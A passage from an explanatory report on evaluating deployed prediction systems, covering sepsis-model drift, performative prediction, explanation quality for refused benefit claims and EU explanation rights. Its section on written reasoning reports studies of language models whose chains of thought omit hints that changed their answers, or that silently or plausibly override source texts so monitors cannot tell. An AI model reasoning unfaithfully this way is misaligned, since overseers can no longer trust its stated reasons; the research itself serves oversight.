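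Dropout takes years to observe, and such delays are common. Okunola notes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that tracking inputs and outputs may miss changes that matter to patients, while tracking outcomes requires data that hospitals may not have. US and European regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect drift.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

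Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In the outside test mentioned earlier, a 2021 study of nearly 40,000 stays at one hospital, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with the company's reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 patients flagged.

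Part of the gap arose because the two sides defined success differently. The company had trained the model to predict sepsis at the moment clinicians recognised it, while the outside researchers left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in. The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study whose researchers thought the model might be picking up doctors' suspicions from the data. Such a score drifts easily, because if doctors start ordering antibiotics sooner, it rises sooner even though the patients are no different.

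The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

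In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the alarm set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

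The 2021 results are therefore a poor guide to version 2. They are still relevant to many hospitals, because in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were using version 1 and 95 were using version 2.

Even with version 2, a score does not mean the same thing everywhere. To catch 60% of cases, the alarm threshold had to be 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The 60% figure also overstates the share of cases caught. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that gap. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the alarm's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

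The alarm may also have affected the labels. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection). An alarm can prompt both orders and so appear to have been right. Wong and colleagues think this probably had little effect, because recorded sepsis did not become more common after version 2 arrived, and staff had already been receiving alarms from version 1.

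Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding version 2's scores from staff. They tested it on 198,494 hospital visits in the Boston area, using three official definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
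| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The AUC of 0.89 is within Wong and colleagues' range for the same definition, which suggests that alarms had not greatly inflated their results. But the table also shows how a hospital could mistake a change of definition for drift. If it switched from SEP-1 to Adult Sepsis Event between two annual reports, the AUC would fall by 0.09 even with the same model and the same kind of patients.

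Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUC for each week and found no drift. But their data ran only from mid-March to August, so they missed most of the winter, when respiratory infections are most common. Neither study was designed to test whether the model saves lives.

### When a provider changes the model

Epic gave its new model a version number, and hospitals could decide when to switch. But a company that offers a language model over the internet can replace it under the same name without telling customers. It can also change the hidden instructions, the safety filter or the search tool around the model. Any of these changes can make an earlier evaluation out of date, and a customer may notice only that the answers seem different.

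Customers can check for such changes by saving a set of cases and running them again at regular intervals. Suppose a benefits office has 200 old claims with agreed answers, and compares this week's results with last month's:

| | Right this week | Wrong this week |
|---|---|---|
| Right last month | 166 | 14 |
| Wrong last month | 16 | 4 |

Although accuracy has risen from 90% to 91%, the system now gets 14 claims wrong that it used to get right. Caseworkers who had learned which kinds of claim to double-check may now be checking the wrong ones. An office that kept only the totals would miss the new errors, so the office should store every answer as well as the score.

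Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the office also needs to know how much variation is normal. It can run the 200 claims twice on the same day. If about 30 results also differ between those two runs, the table is not evidence of a new model. If only five differ, something has probably changed.

A contract can require the provider to announce changes and keep the old version available while the customer tests the new one. Providers eventually retire old models, so this only postpones the problem, but it lets the office find the 14 new mistakes before claimants do.

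### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A system can also cause drift by influencing the outcomes it predicts, which is called performative prediction. Fybish and Susnjak describe a self-fulfilling case in which a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also be self-defeating, as when a hospital predicts that a patient will return and arranges extra care to prevent it.

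*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy for end-stage cancer only to the patients likely to live longest, because the treatment has severe side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones do not respond at all.

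With 100 patients in each group, the results might be:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Deaths | 100 | 120 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model gives only two scores, so its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast ones. When everyone is treated, both shares are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow tumours (75%) and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast ones (67%), so the AUC rises to 0.71. Withholding the treatment causes 20 more deaths and widens the gap in survival between patients with slow and fast tumours, which makes the patients easier to rank.

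The general rule is that the AUC rises when the groups' outcomes move apart and falls when they move closer together. Whether that is good depends on who gained or lost treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination:

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
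| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. Doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention scores meant to avoid overtreating small cell lung cancer patients with a poor outlook. In their simulations, the same kind of harm also occurred with more ordinary treatments, which worked about equally well for both groups, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

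The table is only a rough guide for a real hospital because it is based on a model that uses a single yes-or-no feature, a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, and a mix of patients that stays the same. Most hospitals already treat some patients and not others, and the AUC can also change if the mix of patients or the link between features and outcomes changes.

### Why unchanged calibration is a bad sign

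In the radiotherapy example, calibration is a better warning than the AUC. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. Still, a hospital shouldn't want calibration to stay perfect, because Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed the outcome it predicts.

Suppose a model gives some patients a 40% chance of survival. If it was calibrated on past records, 40% of such patients survived under the old treatment policy. If it is still calibrated under the new policy, 40% still survive, so any change in their treatment made no difference to their survival on average. If the same is true at every score, the model has saved no lives overall.

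Van Amsterdam and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the hospital had instead withheld radiotherapy from patients with slow tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided severe side effects.

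### A warning system that looks worse because it works

Suppose a hospital model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. At first the hospital runs it silently. Then it shows nurses the alarms, and they prevent 30 of the 40 cases among flagged patients:

| | Alarms hidden | Alarms shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
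| All who deteriorate | 58 | 28 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The number of patients who deteriorate has halved, but the model's measured accuracy has fallen sharply, and nine in ten alarms now look false. If the nurses had prevented 38 of the 40 cases, flagged patients would have had the same 2% risk as everyone else, and the AUC would have been 0.5. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) describes the same effect for a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. The model appears less accurate as the drugs prevent more infections.

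A hospital could therefore withdraw a system that was helping its patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results like those of the 2021 sepsis study might partly reflect this effect. It is unlikely to be the main reason for that study's results. When Wong and colleagues later ran both versions on the same patients, staff saw only version 2's alarms, so any success in preventing sepsis should have lowered mainly version 2's measured performance. Version 2 still ranked patients better than version 1 at every site.

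### Stable models and optimal models

Teams usually respond to a falling AUC by retraining the model on recent data. In the warning example, this would be a mistake. Only 10% of flagged patients in the recent records deteriorate, so the retrained model gives such patients a 10% risk. If nurses act only on risks of 20% or more, they stop helping these patients, and the share who deteriorate returns to 40%. The next retraining raises the predicted risk to 40%, nurses start helping again, and the cycle repeats.

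Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a theory of when such cycles end. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use it. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data D. The performative risk is a model's error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A test before launch measures the error on old data instead.

A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that arise from its use. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A developer can check stability by collecting current data, retraining and seeing whether the new model does better. Optimality is much harder to check, because it depends on the data that would arise from using every other possible model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data from its use give no reason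 to change it, even if a very different model would work better.

Repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount, β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the model during training, and γ measures how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining settles if people respond weakly enough to the predictions to keep this ratio below 1.

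Suppose a navigation app predicts the delay on a shortcut. When it predicts a longer delay, more drivers avoid the shortcut and the actual delay is shorter. Suppose the delay in minutes is 30 minus half the prediction, and each day the app predicts the previous day's delay. For squared error on a single number, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.5. Starting from 10 minutes, the predictions go to 25, 17.5, 21.25 and 19.4, and their distance from 20 halves each day.

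If drivers react more strongly, so that the delay is 44 minus 1.2 times the prediction, a prediction of 20 minutes would still come true. But if the app starts at 19, its predictions over the next three days are 21.2, 18.6 and 21.7, each further from 20 than the one before.

The hospital's alarm violates the condition in a different way. When the predicted risk rises from just under 20% to just over it, the actual risk falls from 40% to 10%. The fall is this large however small the rise, so no value of ε is large enough to satisfy the condition. Such cut-offs are common, and Wisconsin's dropout labels also had them.

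### Accurate predictions that nobody should want

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions are possible even when a small change in a prediction makes the outcome jump. Accurate here means calibrated, both overall and within each group in any chosen collection. The proof assumes that predictions affect people's outcomes but not their recorded features. The method predicts for one person at a time and adjusts its rule after each outcome. For new people, it picks one of these past rules at random. Halving the remaining calibration error takes four times as many people.

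The random choice is essential. In the hospital example, no single prediction comes true if the model gives it to all the flagged patients. But suppose the model gives a random two thirds of them a risk just above 20% and the rest a risk just below it. Nurses help the patients above 20%, of whom 10% deteriorate, and don't help the others, of whom 40% deteriorate. Overall, 20% deteriorate, which is about what the model predicted.

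This model is almost perfectly calibrated but unacceptable. Of 100 flagged patients, 20 deteriorate, compared with 10 if the model had kept wrongly predicting 40% for everyone.

Perdomo gives a more abstract example in which calibrated predictions are also as imprecise as possible. The chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% will be right on average, but will have a squared error of about 0.25. A forecaster who always says 100% will have an error of 0.01, because the event will happen 99% of the time. Always saying 0% gives the same error, because the event will then happen 1% of the time.

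If the event is graduation, these last two forecasters are equally accurate, even though nearly all the students graduate under one and almost none under the other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which reduces error by fitting the current data better, from steering, which reduces it by changing the data. Steering is often the purpose of a prediction in a school or hospital. But a developer who rewards only accuracy rewards steering people towards any predictable outcome, whether good or bad.

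### Comparing the remedies

**Held-back comparison groups** are the most informative remedy. The hospital scores every patient but hides the score for a random few. If it hid 10 of the 100 alarms per 1,000 patients in the warning example, about four of those 10 patients would deteriorate, compared with one if nurses had seen the alarms. The hospital would learn that the model still ranks patients well (an AUC of 0.81 in this group) and that showing the alarms prevents most of the harm.

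Hiding alarms means that three more patients per 1,000 deteriorate. *Post-Market Surveillance* warns that this becomes harder to justify once a tool is part of standard care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster-randomised trial, which raises the same ethical problem while it runs but need not continue forever. A hospital could also hide only alarms close to the cut-off, where staff are least sure that acting helps, but it would then learn little about the patients at highest risk.

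For any such comparison, the hospital must record what the model predicted. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that even a complete record is generally not enough if the predictions follow a fixed rule. If the model flags everyone with a high fever and nobody else, the hospital cannot use the records to separate the effect of the flag from the effect of the fever. Some randomness in the predictions solves this. Predictions that fall into a few categories can also help if the risk itself changes smoothly. The Wisconsin researchers used a similar idea when they compared students on either side of a cut-off.

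**Modelling outcomes under a stated treatment** means predicting what would happen to each patient with the treatment and without it. In the radiotherapy example, the model would predict a 60% chance of survival either way for patients with slow tumours, and a 40% chance with treatment and 20% without for patients with fast tumours. These predictions would show the hospital whom to treat, and they would remain valid after it changed its policy, as long as the treatment and the patients stayed the same.

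The data is hard to get. The hospital had treated everyone, so its records contained nothing about survival without radiotherapy. It would need a trial, or records from hospitals that had treated similar patients differently. But doctors at those hospitals may have chosen treatments for unrecorded reasons, which would make the estimates wrong in the same way as those for the bank's refused applicants.

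**Judging outcomes instead of accuracy** avoids the paradoxes of the AUC, because deaths are bad whether or not a model predicted them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise US and European guidance on medical AI for focusing on predictive performance, and suggest that hospitals may also need to monitor treatment decisions and patients' outcomes. Monitoring outcomes is the easiest remedy to start with, but alone it is only a before-and-after comparison, with the usual weaknesses.

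Dividing outcomes by group makes them much more informative. In the radiotherapy example, a rise from 100 to 120 deaths among 200 patients is unlikely to be chance, but it could be. Among patients with fast tumours, who lost their treatment, survival fell from 40% to 20%, which is hard to explain by chance. Survival among patients with slow tumours stayed at 60%, so a general decline in care is an unlikely cause. A hospital that records whose treatment changed can make this comparison without withholding anything from anyone.

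## What makes an explanation good

Outcome records can show whether a system helps claimants as a group, but a claimant whom it turns down also wants to know why. The explanation she gets may be good in one respect and useless in another, so evaluators need to keep four qualities apart:

- **Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output.
- **Comprehensibility** is whether the person who receives the explanation can understand it.
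- **Usefulness for a decision** is whether the explanation helps someone who has to act on the output, such as a caseworker, to act better.
- **Usefulness for change or challenge** is whether it helps the affected person to get a different result or to contest the one she got.

### One refused claim

Suppose a benefits office uses a model that scores each claim for risk of ineligibility by adding up 200 weighted features, and the office refuses every claim that scores 50 or more. Nora's claim scores 60. A €300 deposit adds 35 points because the model treats it as undeclared income, although it was a friend repaying a loan. A missing savings statement adds 25 points, and her other features cancel out.

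The office could send Nora any of these explanations:

| Explanation | Faithful | Nora can understand it | Helps a caseworker decide | Helps Nora change or contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of all 200 weights, with her values | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Your income is too high for this benefit" | No | Yes | No | No |
| "60% of claims with this score turn out to be ineligible" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
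| "Send us your savings statement and we will approve the claim" | In part | Yes | No | Yes |

The sentence about income is the worst of these because it sounds like a proper reason, but Nora's income is below the limit and the model never compares the two. She may give up or appeal on the wrong point. The 60% figure is true, and a caseworker can tell from it that four in ten such refusals would be mistakes, but it doesn't show Nora what raised her score. The advice about the savings statement works, since it brings her score down to 35. But she would not learn from it that the office had counted a loan as income, and the same mistake could lead to her next claim being refused.

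A better letter would name both the deposit and the missing statement, and add that fixing either one is enough for approval. It would take two sentences and have all four qualities.

### How to test an explanation

To test an explanation's faithfulness, an evaluator can replace the features listed as important with neutral values in turn, starting with the top one, and record how far the model's score moves each time. For example, setting Nora's deposit to zero takes her score from 60 to 25. The evaluator then does the same with randomly chosen features. If the explanation is faithful, the listed features should move the score much more than the random ones.

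This test misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose the model also finds the €300 in tax records and counts whichever figure is larger. Removing only the bank deposit or only the tax figure then changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Removing many features can also produce a claim that nobody could submit, from a person with no income, rent or address. The model's response to such a claim is a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

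Another check is whether the explanation depends on the model at all. The evaluator replaces the numbers the model learned in training with random ones and generates the explanation again for the same case. This is most useful for heat maps, which highlight the parts of a scan that supposedly mattered. If the map looks the same after the replacement, it is probably just tracing outlines in the scan. But passing the test proves little, because a wrong explanation can also change with the model. A program that always named the least important features would pass, even though every explanation it gave would be wrong.

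A third test is whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. One group reads explanations of some of the model's decisions and then predicts its behavior on new or edited cases. Another group makes the same predictions without explanations, and the difference in accuracy measures how much the explanations helped. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this test to language models, with an AI agent as the predictor. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 of 30. A reader could predict this drop if told that the names misled the model, but not if told that the model is bad at arithmetic.

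Karvonen and colleagues collected many such edits and asked the agent which of them would change a model's behaviour. They also let it consult one of three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of the tools made the agent's predictions better than those it made from the conversation alone, although the same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests where researchers had planted a hidden behaviour in a model. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. A refusal letter has the same defect if it lists "income, savings and address" as the factors considered without saying which of them led to the refusal.

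An explanation can score too well on a prediction test if it confirms what people already expect. If most refusals involve undeclared income, a reader who always guesses that reason will do well without understanding anything about Nora's case. The score also depends heavily on which cases the evaluator picks.

Finally, an evaluator can check whether advice works when somebody follows it. The office edits a copy of the claim as the advice recommends and runs the model again. It should also follow up with real claimants, because a successful rerun doesn't show whether they can do what the letter recommends or whether the model will stay the same. Suppose the model accepts 95 of 100 edited claims. If only 60 of those 95 claimants can get the document they need, and a model update makes the advice obsolete for 15 of the 60, then 45 people get the benefit.

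Advice can pass this test and still be bad. Telling Nora to have the €300 paid into somebody else's account would also have worked, but it would have been gaming the system and left the office's mistake uncorrected.

An average score on any of the four tests can hide differences between groups. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that rates surgeons' skill. For one skill, its explanations scored about 0.54 out of 1 for reliability when surgeons operated on smaller prostates, but 0.47 when they operated on larger ones.

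### Do explanations help people notice wrong advice?

Regulators have called for explanations partly in the hope that staff will use them to catch a model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of them also saw image-based explanations. Their accuracy changed as follows:

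| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model's explanations revealed its fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Yet clinicians who saw the explanations were only 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may therefore have had no effect, or they may have undone nearly two thirds of the harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy among clinicians who saw explanations in a passage on how explanations can backfire. That result doesn't support the claim, because accuracy fell further without explanations.

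Newer experiments have found similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), some people got a single recommendation from an AI and others got separate advice based on each kind of data, with or without plain-language explanations. Explanations raised "appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points for the single recommendation and 3.8 for the separate advice. But people did not reject wrong advice more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%).

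A score like this can rise even when people have not become better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and explanations raise the acceptance of right advice from 80% to 85%. With the rejection rates above, appropriate reliance goes from 72% to 75.5%. The gain comes entirely from people agreeing with the AI more often, which helps as long as it is usually right. Evaluators should therefore report acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice separately.

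There is little reliable evidence on how explanations help people use AI with medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it because the heat map always came last. In another, 118 people without medical expertise compared three types of explanation. They understood, trusted and liked the type that showed how an image would have to differ for the AI to reach another conclusion more than the other two. These ratings are not evidence that the explanation would reduce the number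 of missed tumours.

No explanation format is best for everyone. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier experiments in which non-experts did better only when they saw similar past cases with known answers. Highlighting the important features did not help, and in one experiment people given highlights did worse than people with no AI advice. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which highlighted features helped radiologists more than comparisons with typical examples did, perhaps because radiologists already know what a typical case looks like.

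The user's experience seems to matter more than the explanation's format. The same literature review cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. Explanations may also harm inexperienced users most. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin conditions in which explanations, including ones written by a language model, made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better.

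These results make sense if an explanation exposes an error only when it is easier to check than the case itself. A caseworker who reads that the model counted €300 as income can look at the bank statement and see the friend's name within a minute. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the left lung still has to decide whether the patch is pneumonia, which was the original question. The bone-density maps were an exception because they highlighted a plainly irrelevant area, but even then the map helps only if a busy clinician asks why that area is bright. Interfaces that force people to stop and think have reduced over-reliance in some studies, with or without a better explanation.

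### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a text known as a chain of thought. It is usually easy to read, but that doesn't make it faithful. The standard test plants a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
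4. Count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained one. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% of these runs for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training differences explained more of this range than model size did.

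How often a model mentions the cues that influence it matters to anyone who reads its reasoning to look for problems. Suppose an improper cue decides 100 of 1,000 answers, and the reasoning mentions the cue only when it decided the answer. If the model mentions it in 40% of those 100 cases, 960 answers have reasoning that omits the cue, and the cue still decided 60 of them, or about 6%. Reading the reasoning has lowered the risk only from 10% to 6%. If the model mentions the cue 90% of the time, the risk falls to about 1%. In both cases, a mention of the cue is strong evidence of a problem, and much stronger than the evidence its absence gives that an answer is sound.

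Young also counted keywords and found that the private reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer did so in only 28.6%. He suggests that models suppress the information. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning, including any mention of hints. Either way, users who see only the final answer usually won't see the hint acknowledged.

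All these rates are approximate. When Young applied three automatic classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was 53.9% for hints about the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. An earlier study of logic puzzles found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so a single figure for a model can be misleading.

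Researchers have also tested whether a model's written reasoning steps affect its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined whether each step was necessary and whether it was sufficient for the answer in 16 leading models, including GPT-5.4. It cites a finding that corrupting a step no longer affects the answer once the model is 70% to 85% of the way through its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models often keep writing long after the answer is fixed, but that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy for a hard calculation than for a quick judgement about a claimant.

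In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to predict whether it would use a hint. Before the model had written a word, the classifiers could predict this as well as another language model could after reading the entire chain of thought.

Reasoning can also mislead even when it mentions what really influenced the answer. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that had to work from a source text but overrode what it contained. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's chains of thought, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o typically departed from the source without saying so. The paper describes Claude's pattern as more dangerous, because a monitor sees responsible-looking reasoning and cannot tell that the model has swapped one task for another. That is true of a monitor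 who hasn't seen the instructions. A monitor who has both the instructions and the reasoning can catch a stated override but not a silent one.

Developers can train models to write more faithful reasoning, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an improvement on one measure may not carry over to others. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They instead trained a model to predict how edits to a prompt would change its behaviour, and this carried over better to new kinds of prompt. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes a related check that needs no planted hint. The tester changes the factors given as decisive in the reasoning and sees whether the answer changes accordingly. A benefits office could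 do this with a copy of Nora's claim.

### What the law requires

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She asked for an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court, which ruled in February 2025.

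According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let her understand and challenge the decision.

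The ruling covers most of the qualities in Nora's table. The phrase "actually applied" requires faithfulness, which rules out the invented sentence about her income. The list of 200 weights fails because she couldn't understand it, and the 60% figure fails because it contains no information about her data. The court did not specify how to prove that an explanation is faithful, but the removal test would be sensible evidence for an office to keep on file.

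A company that considers the information a trade secret has to give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law may not automatically exclude the right whenever a trade secret is involved.

The GDPR right concerns decisions made by automated means. If a caseworker had refused Nora after looking at the score, she would more likely need Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. The text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation using the system must provide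 them, so Nora would write to the benefits office, not its software supplier. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her this right.

It is less clear whether Nora could rely on Article 86 today. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 this summer. But they did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses relevant here, such as employment, education and access to essential services, those rules start only on 2 December 2027. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex gives late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. An office could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that date. Nora could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses,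 which already exists.

Lawyers and campaigners also disagree about how much an office has to disclose. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that people must learn enough to recognise a breach of the law, such as unsupervised use of the system or biased data. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked. This would make complaints far more effective, but it goes well beyond the present wording, "the main elements of the decision", so a claimant who relied on that wording might not get it.

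### Performance, simple models or reasons

Some researchers would largely give up on explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI* argues that verifying how a system performs is a more reliable way to make AI trustworthy than explaining its outputs. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The argument is strong for hospitals. If heat maps don't help doctors catch errors, the money is better spent on a trial and on finding out which patients the model gets wrong.

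It is much weaker for Nora. An office that decides 100,000 claims with 98% accuracy gets 2,000 wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't help any of those 2,000 people show that their own decision was wrong. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (Reed, Grieman and Early, 2021) makes the same point about courts. A wrong diagnosis does not prove that a doctor was careless, because careful doctors also make mistakes. The court has to know what she took into account and compare that with what a reasonable doctor would have done. A performance figure covers all cases together, so it reveals little about how anyone reached a particular diagnosis.

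Others would allow only interpretable models in such decisions, meaning models simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The explanation is then the calculation itself, so it is certain to be faithful. The usual objection is that these models are less accurate, but the difference can be small, as it was for the one-page decision tree in the German study of jobseekers. For scans and free text, nobody has a one-page model that performs about as well as the more complex ones, so banning all other models would lead to deaths in some hospitals.

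An interpretable model doesn't guarantee that people will understand it either. Reed and colleagues point out that a system is a black box for anyone who cannot understand the explanation, even if a developer can. The model that refused Nora only adds up weighted features, so it is interpretable by most definitions, but the full list of weights didn't help her.

BEUC holds the third position, that people are owed reasons however accurate the system is. A sceptic could object that humans often make up their reasons afterwards. Reed and colleagues concede this, and it is a good reason not to accept an explanation just because it is fluent, whether it comes from a caseworker or a language model. But a benefits office has to state the facts and the rule that justify the refusal, not reconstruct anyone's thoughts. Nora or a judge can check both the facts and the rule, and could find that a statement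 such as "You had €300 of undeclared income in March" is false, whether a person or a machine produced it.

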